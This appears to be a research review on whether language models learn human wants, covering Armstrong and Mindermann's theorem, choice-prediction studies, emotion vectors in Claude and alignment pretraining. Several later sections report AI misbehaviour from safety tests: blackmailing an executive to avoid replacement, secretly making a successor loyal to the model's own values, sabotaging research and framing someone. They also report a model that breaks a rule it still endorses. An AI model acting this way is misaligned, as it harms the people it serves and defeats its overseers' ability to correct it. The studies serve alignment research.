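These accounts are silly, and scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x.

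Anyone who has a fitting pair can get π by applying p to R, which takes only a little extra code. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. Going the other way, anyone who has π can build the pair in which the smoker wants nothing by adding a few lines, so K(p_π, 0) is at most K(π) plus another small constant. Together these give

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The same reasoning works for the other two degenerate pairs. All three are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest account of the smoker.

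The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how far he falls short of his own aims in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, to show how much detail this takes. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of each person's social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to say how strong the effect is for that person and each product, and nobody knows a simple rule for working this out from behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and their argument for it is informal.

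The conjecture might be false. Perhaps the shortest program that produces the smoker's behaviour computes what he wants and then adds his lapses, because that is roughly how he works. The degenerate pairs contain π, so they would have to contain this program too, and the sensible account would be a few lines shorter. That advantage would be unreliable, because changing the programming language can easily add or remove more than a few lines.

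The sensible account would also have a close rival. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does, and its description is only two minus signs longer. In this account, the smoker wants to be ill but is very bad at getting what he wants. Smoking serves that want, but most of what he does works against it, such as eating well, looking both ways before crossing the road, and seeing his dentist.

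Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the smoker who wants nothing, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π itself. Requiring only that the wants be simple favours him too, because wanting nothing is the simplest option. Armstrong has acknowledged that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but then slightly less degenerate ones take their place. For example, the smoker might want nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, want to do exactly what he does. Armstrong argues that an engineer who excluded all of these would have more or less written down the sensible account by hand.

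### What people write about each other's wants

Yet the smoker's friends easily agree that he wants to quit and that the cigarettes are a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what a mistake looks like. They argue that nobody could get these assumptions from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone.

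People also write down the judgements these assumptions lead to. Novels, advice columns and leaflets about addiction are full of claims about what somebody really wants. To predict how a sentence like "He bought another pack, though what he really wanted was" will continue, a language model has to ascribe wants much as the writer would. The theorem allows for this, because it permits perfect prediction of behaviour, and ascribing a want is itself behaviour. So training a model to predict text encourages it to learn how people ascribe wants, whether or not their ascriptions are right.

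*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hope that engineers could teach a system roughly what a preference is by giving it a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, and the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. The system could then use everything that psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction contain about preferences.

But statements are behaviour too. The account in which the smoker wants to do exactly what he does explains why he says "I want to quit" as well as why he smokes. It works equally well for his sister's reply, for the psychologist who writes a paper about them both, and for everyone else on Earth, so adding more people's behaviour doesn't rule it out. Armstrong compares statements like the smoker's to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. To treat the smoker's words as evidence of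 what he wants, a reader has to assume that he is sincere.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people have to learn about their own values from experience because they can't observe them directly. If so, the smoker could be sincere about what they want and still be wrong about it.

Armstrong also cites a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would want to know whether the quotation is genuine and what wars Herodotus had seen. But reading it that way already requires a good idea of what preferences and beliefs are, which the system was supposed to learn from the text.

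This objection is weaker against a language model than it first appears. Writers report what people say they want, but they also say when someone is lying, as in "He told her he wanted to quit, mostly to end the conversation." A model can therefore learn when people believe such statements and when they don't. It learns something like *what people would say a person wants if they knew the facts*, which researchers could in principle find in the model using labelled examples. The objection then applies to the step from this to what the person does want. That step assumes that people's shared judgements are roughly right, which most people would grant in the smoker's case.

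It is harder to accept that wants could be picked out in the model where people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about which of two gambles it was rational to choose. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model trained on everyone's text would probably learn several ways to ascribe wants, and the one it used would depend on whose writing it was continuing.

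In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, wants and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a bias, and paying more because it tastes better is a preference, but Armstrong argues that the two are formally very similar. A system could then match people's labels on those examples but misclassify other cases. A more intelligent system would have the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the categories themselves.

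### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's results are about what can be inferred from behaviour, so they leave open what is inside a network that predicts it. Training doesn't search for the shortest program, and a network can predict the smoker without dividing him into a planner and a reward. It might also contain a variable that closely tracks what his friends would say he wants.

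Looking inside an agent can reveal wants that its behaviour doesn't. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the stronger hand. She calls in both cases, although the two wants are exact opposites in this situation. Her algorithm would show which want she has, because the money-seeking version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the flattering version estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below a half.

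This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the algorithm refer to. In the second part of *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong points out that even a complete wiring diagram of an agent doesn't label which parts are "beliefs" and which are "preferences". Somebody has to add those labels using assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

A commenter on that post gives a reason to expect a useful division between aims and skills anyway. In ice hockey, the teams switch ends after the first period. A description that stores each team's aim separately from its skills needs only a small change then, while one that lists what every player does in every position needs rewriting. Armstrong replies that people find this division easy because they already have a theory of mind, and that it is worth investigating empirically whether it is also easy for a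 machine without one.

The hockey example matters more for real networks than for the theorem's ideal observer. The observer knows what the smoker would do in every possible situation, while a network is trained on only a tiny sample of human behavior and has to predict the rest. The degenerate pairs are useless for this, since R_π is just a list of the smoker's actions. A variable for his wish to be healthy helps predict what he will say to a doctor, search for online, and feel about his brother's cough. So limits on data and memory, which the theorem leaves out, somewhat favor representing wants separately, though they don't determine exactly where a network would draw the line between a want and a bias.

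The problem of the two minus signs is also less serious in practice. If a network has a direction in its activations that tracks how much the smoker wants to quit, one clear example is enough to show which end means "wants to quit".

Researchers, though, have no independent way to check the exact content of the wants. In the belief-state experiments, they could compare a probe's output with the hidden machine that had generated the data. A probe for the smoker's wants has to learn from people's judgements of what he wants, so if it succeeds, it has found a representation of those judgements.

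## What do tests show that current models know about human wants?

Tests of language models use records of what people choose, which answers they like and how they say they feel as proxies for what they want. A model can easily represent wants implicitly, so the tests mainly show whether those wants can be decoded from the model and whether the model uses or pursues them.

### Predicting people's choices

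One kind of test gives a model the record of an experiment and measures the probability it assigns to each choice the participant made. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of 90% of the participants.

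Each model's score is the pretraining loss (in nats), averaged over the participants' choices, so lower is better. On the remaining participants, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, Llama 56% and the psychologists' models 57%. Pretraining alone had therefore brought Llama almost level with the psychologists' models.

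Centaur also did well on experiments unlike those in its training data. On a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, it scored 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model (lower is better). On logic questions, which its training data left out, it scored 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama.

In many of these experiments, though, the instructions tell participants what to aim for, such as winning as many points as possible. Participants differ in how they explore, what they remember and which mistakes they make. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, such experiments test what a model has learned about people's planners more than about their reward functions.

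A model can also predict choices without using the participant's aim. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and did so again when given a false instruction always to answer "J". But the transcript still reported how many points each choice earned, which weakens this evidence because a reader could work out the aim from the points. Liu and Ding also deleted everything except the participant's key presses, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. In that test, it must have relied on patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. It predicted significantly better with the full text, however, so those patterns explain only part of its success.

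*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The objection doesn't rule out a representation of wants inside Centaur, but it means that good predictions can't establish one.

### What post-training changes

Most people only use post-trained models, which are slightly worse than base models at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on Psych-201, a larger collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step.

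These gaps are small but have grown. In the Qwen family's instruction-following models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people.

Many of the tasks in Psych-201 have little to do with wants. In one, participants press a key to say whether "seaplane" is an English word. The games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) are more relevant. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and they get nothing if they never agree. Knowing how much someone cares about money, fairness and getting even helps to predict whether they will accept an offer.

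Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, on 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-choice games. For each decision, they recorded the probability the model gave to "accept" or its equivalent, then correlated these probabilities with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, the base model still had the higher correlation about five times as often as the post-trained one, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

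The post-trained models did better on simpler decisions. They won about four times as many comparisons as they lost on games played only once, and about twice as many on choices between lotteries. Even in the longer games, they were ahead in the first round. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards how people think one should behave. This helps when people make the textbook choice, but in a longer game, a player who has received two insulting offers may turn down a third that she would have accepted at the start.

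Post-training rewards answers that people like to receive from an assistant, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that these may differ from the answers people would give themselves. Among human-written answers on websites such as StackExchange, giving more weight to those readers preferred moved the target away from what people typically write. Post-training may therefore teach a model more about what users want from it while making it worse at predicting how people bargain with each other.

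Post-training doesn't always cause this loss. Centaur's extra training was a kind of post-training, and it improved predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data.

### Averages, individuals and groups

A model can be accurate about people in general without being accurate about individuals. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts.

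Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, put a size on this kind of knowledge. They gave language models short descriptions of Americans from a household survey, with details such as age, job, schooling and marital status, and asked for predictions about each person. They then trained an ordinary statistical algorithm on real answers from the survey and increased the amount of data until it predicted as well as the language model. The *equivalent sample size* is

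N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM),

where e(N) is the algorithm's average error after training on N people and e(LLM) is the language model's. For whether someone owns a home, N* was about 600. For hourly wages it was only about 20. Home ownership is also an imperfect guide to wants, since plenty of tenants would like to buy.

Personal details helped much less in Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues put facts such as a participant's age, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnosis before the transcript, predictions changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The details made little difference even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

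A person's own answers and writing should be more revealing. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave models some of what a person had said and asked them to predict the rest. For instance, a model might see someone's views on family and work, then predict whether that person thinks cheating on taxes is ever justifiable. Across 29 kinds of data, leading general-purpose models correctly predicted 39% to 42% of answers. Chiron, a language model that Ye and colleagues trained for this task, got 50%. This suggests that the general-purpose models miss some of the information about individuals in their answers and writing, although some of Chiron's lead may come from having learned how people in general answer such questionnaires.

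General-purpose models also make people too similar to each other, which has odd consequences when researchers use them to simulate experiments. Researchers often report the effect of a treatment as

d = (average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation.

Suppose a charity's appeal raises people's willingness to give by half a point on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 2, so d is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If a model predicts that rise exactly but its simulated people's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2, its d is 2.5. In tests on published experiments, the leading models' estimates of d were off by 1.25 to 3.9 on average, while Chiron's were off by 0.22. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, also found that training on real responses helps. In new studies, their version of Qwen2.5-14B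 came 26% closer to the spread of human answers than the original, and 13% closer than GPT-4o.

Models represent the wants of some groups less accurately than those of others. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that language models reduce demographic groups to stereotypes and only weakly capture differences in preferences between countries. They attribute this partly to post-training, which pools many people's feedback and so favours the most common preferences.

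In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked a 2021 base version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The model recast Australia's gun laws as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better. Although GPT-3 had the texts in front of it, it replaced some of their values with ones more common in American writing. GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, and newer models would probably summarise these texts correctly.

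People who write little online are probably at a further disadvantage. Gu and colleagues found in experiments with invented biographies that a model may learn almost nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its data. If a community's wants differ from everyone else's and rarely appear in text, a model that predicts the majority's wants instead will make few extra errors on its training data. The size of this effect in current models is unclear, since neither Johnson and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues measured how much each group had written.

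The wording of a question can also hide what a model has learned. The base models that Shapira and colleagues tested predicted decisions well when the prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured data, with the decision left blank. When the prompt asked in ordinary language, the models put so little probability on any of the possible decisions that the researchers couldn't use the results. Questions in ordinary documents aren't always followed by answers, so a base model may fail this kind of test because of the prompt.

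### A model's own probabilities as a judge

Other tests concern judging answers, which is normally done by a separately trained reward model. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this separate training is unnecessary because every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model.

Their argument treats writing as a series of actions. In state s, the text so far, the writer's action a is to add a token, which leads to the next state s′. A language model computes a raw score Q(s, a) for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities π(a | s). Li and colleagues interpret the raw score as the total reward that the writer can expect after choosing that token. Let

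V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where the sum is over all tokens and α is a constant. V(s) is then the value of having reached s, and the reward for the token itself is what remains after subtracting the value of the next state:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When these rewards are added up over a whole answer, each V cancels with the next one, except for the first:

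r(answer) = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The method therefore prefers whichever answer the model considers more probable.

The mathematics is correct, but it equates "probable" with "preferred" only by assuming that the people who wrote the text were close to optimal at getting what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this choosing a planner. It implies that the smoker wants to buy cigarettes at six, because that is what he is most likely to do. This is a softer version of Armstrong and Mindermann's "greedy" account. Li and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can't reveal someone's true reward.

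The method can avoid some of this problem by putting an answer in the prompt and asking whether it is good. The probability of "Yes" then reflects how people evaluate answers as well as how often they write them, which brings the score closer to what people would say they want.

Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. It picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of the trained reward models they list (70.1%). Three other methods that need no extra training, applied to the same language model, scored between 44% and 65%. The method's accuracy varied widely, from 84.7% on ordinary chat to 53.2% on computer code, and on the pairs classed as hard it was 49.4%, no better than chance.

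They also varied whose preferences the model had to judge by. The model chose the preferred answer in an academic set 77% of the time when told to judge as an academic would, but only 30% of the time when given instructions suited to entertainment. The model evidently holds several sets of preferences, and the prompt affects which one it applies.

None of these results shows what pretraining alone provides, because the language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Li and colleagues did use a base model in one experiment, and training it on its own reward raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. But mathematical correctness doesn't depend on what people want, so this gain doesn't show that the base model knew anything about human wants.

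Probabilities are also a crude measure of preferences. An answer that uses an unusual synonym is less probable but no worse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares reward models that differ only in how they compute the score. It finds that models that use token probabilities generalise worse than those that compute the score from the model's activations, mainly because they rely more on superficial features of the wording.

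### Emotions inside a model

The most detailed study of activations is about emotions, which are related to wants but don't determine them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result was a direction in the activations, or *emotion vector*.

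Barenholtz's results with word counts raise the possibility that such vectors detect only vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with nearly identical prompts. In one set, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the vector for "terrified" became more active, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. When a user said they were *not* feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion was active in early layers but faded in later ones.

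The Tylenol user wants more pills but needs a doctor. The model's representation of "terrified" reflects the danger even though the user sounds cheerful, so the model has represented something closer to the need than to the want. But the experiment measured the representation of an emotion, and nobody tested whether the need itself could be decoded from the model.

The model also represents the two speakers' emotions in a dialogue separately, using one set of directions for the current speaker and another set, almost at right angles to the first, for the other speaker. It used the same two sets for a user and an assistant as for two unnamed people, which suggests that it learned them from ordinary human dialogue. The same vectors responded to prompts similarly in the base version of the model, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, so most of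 this structure seems to come from pretraining.

To test whether Claude uses the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting spreadsheets or being trusted with something important. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then pushed Claude's activations along an emotion vector while it read about some of the activities. Pushing towards "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and pushing towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. The vectors therefore affect Claude's own stated preferences, but this experiment doesn't show that Claude uses a representation of what its users want.

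*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that these vectors lack much of what emotions do in animals, such as reorganising attention and motivation. This is an objection to the claim that Claude has emotions, but it has little bearing on whether Claude represents other people's emotions.

An emotion narrows down what a person wants but doesn't fully determine it. One prompt came from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The vector for "desperate" responded, as it should, but it can't show whether that person wants a loan, a lawyer or somebody to listen. Evidence about how models represent a user's goals is more limited, though Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, report that one post-trained model updates its internal estimate of a persona much like a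 belief state.

A probe that passes its tests may still be detecting something other than what it was meant to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude continuously represents a character's emotion, even when the character hides it. They trained a probe on generated dialogues covering 15 emotions. On new dialogues in which the speaker concealed their emotion, the probe was right 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, and the test set couldn't reveal this because it came from the same source and had the same quirks.

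The same risk applies to probes for wants. If researchers generate stories about people who want to quit smoking, the stories may share a tone or a typical plot, and a probe can succeed by detecting the tone or plot rather than the want.

### Using a want and acting on it

A model's behavior is the best evidence of whether it pursues people's wants or needs. One user told Claude about weeks of sharp chest pains and added that they were surely nothing to worry about. Claude replied that pains lasting that long needed proper attention. The user seemed to want reassurance, but Claude's reply served their need instead. However, a model could give this reply without representing the user's need if it had only learned a fixed response to chest pain, just as a fixed rule against nuts would have protected Maya.

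Post-training affects this kind of behaviour. Another user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because Claude understood them better. The base model expressed concern but also said it was honoured, and suggested ways to keep up their "special connection". The post-trained model told the user plainly that the isolation was a warning sign. The emotion vectors behave similarly in both versions, so post-training probably changed how the model responds to the user's situation more than how much it infers about it.

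Increasing a single vector could undo some of this. A third user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally answered that coincidence was the most likely explanation and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased the "loving" vector, Claude told the user to think of the paintings as a gift.

In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant at a company. It read emails revealing that Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing the assistant with a new system, was having an affair and was desperate to keep it secret. In 22% of runs, the model tried to blackmail him. Pushing the model towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and pushing it towards "calm" made it rarer. The model was using what Kyle wanted against him, since the threat could only work because he wanted the affair to stay secret.

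## How do explicit statements of wants in the training data shape a model?

Most statements of wants in a training corpus help a model predict what people want, but don't determine what the model will do about it. When Claude threatened to expose Kyle's affair, for example, it had learned what he wanted but wasn't disposed to give it to him. Statements about how an AI acts, and those that developers use directly in post-training, change a model's behaviour the most.

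### The forms that statements take

Requests, complaints and reviews state what the writer wants, as when someone whose kettle breaks asks the shop for a refund. Advice often concerns needs instead. For example, a leaflet may tell people with high blood pressure to take pills they would rather not take. Moral argument is about which wants people should act on. People produce two other forms mainly for AI systems: *preference comparisons*, in which a person says which of two answers is better, and documents that describe how an AI should behave.

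A base model trained on thousands of letters about broken kettles can predict both the customer's demand for a refund and the shop's refusal. The same knowledge would help an assistant settle complaints fairly or put customers off with excuses.

Comparisons and documents about AI affect behaviour more directly. Developers turn comparisons into a reward, and a document about AI can describe the character that the model will later play. Claude's constitution is a long description of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company wrote it primarily for Claude and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should serve the wishes of Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users.

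### Politeness, status and who is speaking

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices suggest. Text is full of stated preferences, but people often have reasons to misstate what they want. A dinner guest asks for a recipe she doesn't want, to please the cook. A junior employee who would rather not work on Saturday tells her manager it is no trouble, while the manager, who has less need to be tactful, writes truthfully that the slides must be ready by Monday. Some wants are also reported by other people or not reported at all. Parents write about what their toddlers want, and mildly content hotel guests may not bother to write a review.

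Pretraining can correct some misstatements of wants, because the data may also include more candid statements. For example, an employee who misstates a want at work may complain to a friend in a message that evening. Misstatements therefore do the most damage to a model's knowledge when nobody writes down the truth.

Insincere statements of wants may be a problem for a model's behaviour, since a model that predicts insincerity well can also produce it. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* gives the example of employers and employees, who act as if they care about each other's interests until the employee resigns or the employer announces layoffs. It argues that human text is full of such pretence because evolution made people self-interested. But removing the self-interest from the text would be a mistake, because a model trained on the result wouldn't understand what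 people want. The essay proposes adding perhaps a trillion tokens of text with two kinds of character, humans who want things for themselves and AIs who want only what is good for the humans. Its claim that no human is truly aligned with another seems too strong, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

In a preference comparison, a crowd worker reveals a preference by choosing between two answers, but that preference is only about the answers. If the question is about chest pain that has lasted three weeks, and he picks the answer that says it's nothing to worry about, the comparison records what he wanted to hear rather than what a patient with that pain needs.

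### Labelling text as good or bad

In an early experiment, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put preferences into pretraining itself. Their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describes training models with 124 million parameters, small by today's standards, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. For each aim, a program scored every sentence or line of the training text.

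The method that worked best overall was *conditional training*. Korbak and colleagues put a label before each segment, "good" if its score was above a threshold and "bad" otherwise, and trained the model to predict labels and text together. For a document with n segments, the model maximises

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ),

where xᵢ is a segment and cᵢ its label. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" label. The average toxicity score of what it wrote was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels.

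This method separates what the model knows from what it tends to write. The model still trains on the insults and learns what an insult looks like, but whether it writes one depends on the label. Simply discarding low-scoring documents also made the output much cleaner, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

Labels worked better when they were used from the start of training than when they were added later. On the measure of leaked personal details, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). A model that trained normally for the first half and then on labelled text scored 0.0018, and one that saw labels only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. However, when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, it kept finding prompts that provoked worse output over ten rounds, for all the training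 methods. The "human preferences" were also very narrow. A program that counts phone numbers reflects one thing people want from a text but contains no information about why they want it.

### Text about how AIs behave

Ordinary web text contains many stories about AIs that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave that way. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. The second was trained on the same text without the documents that mentioned AI, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs faced a temptation, giving in to it in one model's documents and resisting it in the other's.

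The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For each question in the first group, Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations, but they generated none for the second group. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

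| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained on much the same text about people, so the documents probably changed the models' predictions of what an AI would do more than their representations of human wants. The result for the second group also makes it unlikely that the best model had merely memorised answers.

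Much of the difference survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one.

The questions are a weak test of what a model would do with real tools and a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also tested models in conversations and on tasks where they acted as agents. Its researchers trained a base model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, a stage they call *midtraining* because it falls between pretraining and post-training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no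 safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. In conversations, documents about bad AIs usually helped as much as documents about good ones, and on one test they helped more. On the agent tasks, neither kind made a clear difference on average.

One explanation OpenAI offers is that both kinds of document make the concept of alignment more prominent in a model, so later training can make better use of it. If so, the documents in this experiment worked mostly by making the topic familiar, and it mattered little whether the AIs they described behaved well.

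### Teaching reasons

Anthropic had a practical reason to study the same question, since its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests like the one with Kyle. The main measure in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is how often a model misbehaves in three such fictional tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in traps very similar to those in the test. This lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples by also instructing the AI to think about ethics and openness, and removed that instruction before training. The AI in these examples still declined, but it also talked about its values and obligations. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three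 times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many. In it, a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. The answer has to consider what the user wants without simply providing it. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer in the last step of preparing the data, with the relevant part of the constitution provided, and the rate was 19% without this step.

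The researchers conclude that teaching principles works better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence for this, because the AI declined in both sets of examples. The advice data is harder to interpret because it differs from the traps in many ways. Still, the model trained on it also did better in a broader automated assessment than the models trained on traps.

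Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. Training on a large set of both cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of it was written to target blackmail. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's covered only mathematics, code and reasoning.

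Training on documents taught models the facts in the constitution better than training on the same content rewritten as chat. Even so, a model could give one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model hadn't fully adopted the character the documents describe. The study also used a finite set of tests, mostly on two sizes of Claude, and a model can score zero on them and still misbehave elsewhere.

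### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a much wider gap between a model's statements and its actions. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. A clerk can hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which favours crews that have had fewer voyages and never mentions price. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

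In new cases where the charter did not favor the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, which had read about profit-minded clerks and then trained on the same assignments, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The assignments were consistent with either rule, so the documents each model had read determined which rule it followed.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheap crew. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still gave correct answers about the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. In the terms used for people, its stated preferences no longer matched its revealed preferences. A probe or an interview could easily have shown that the model represented the charter,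 but neither would have been a good way to predict which crew it hired.

Only 164 of the 8,192 examples distinguished the two motives, and the rest fitted both equally well. A model that followed the price would have been right on every example, while a model that followed the charter would have been wrong on all 164. So it isn't surprising that these 164 examples outweighed the documents. Real post-training data probably contains many such examples, such as a customer-service transcript in which the assistant talks someone out of a refund they are entitled to.

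Descriptions alone also did little for rules the examples never showed. When the assignments illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses, documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, but the gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. The experiments were set in an invented world, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones they used.

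### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) finds that reward models' answers depend on more than the preference comparisons used to train them. Such comparisons should be the most direct way to tell a model what people want, since a reward model's only job is to predict people's preferences. The study covers ten leading public reward models, six built from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2 family.

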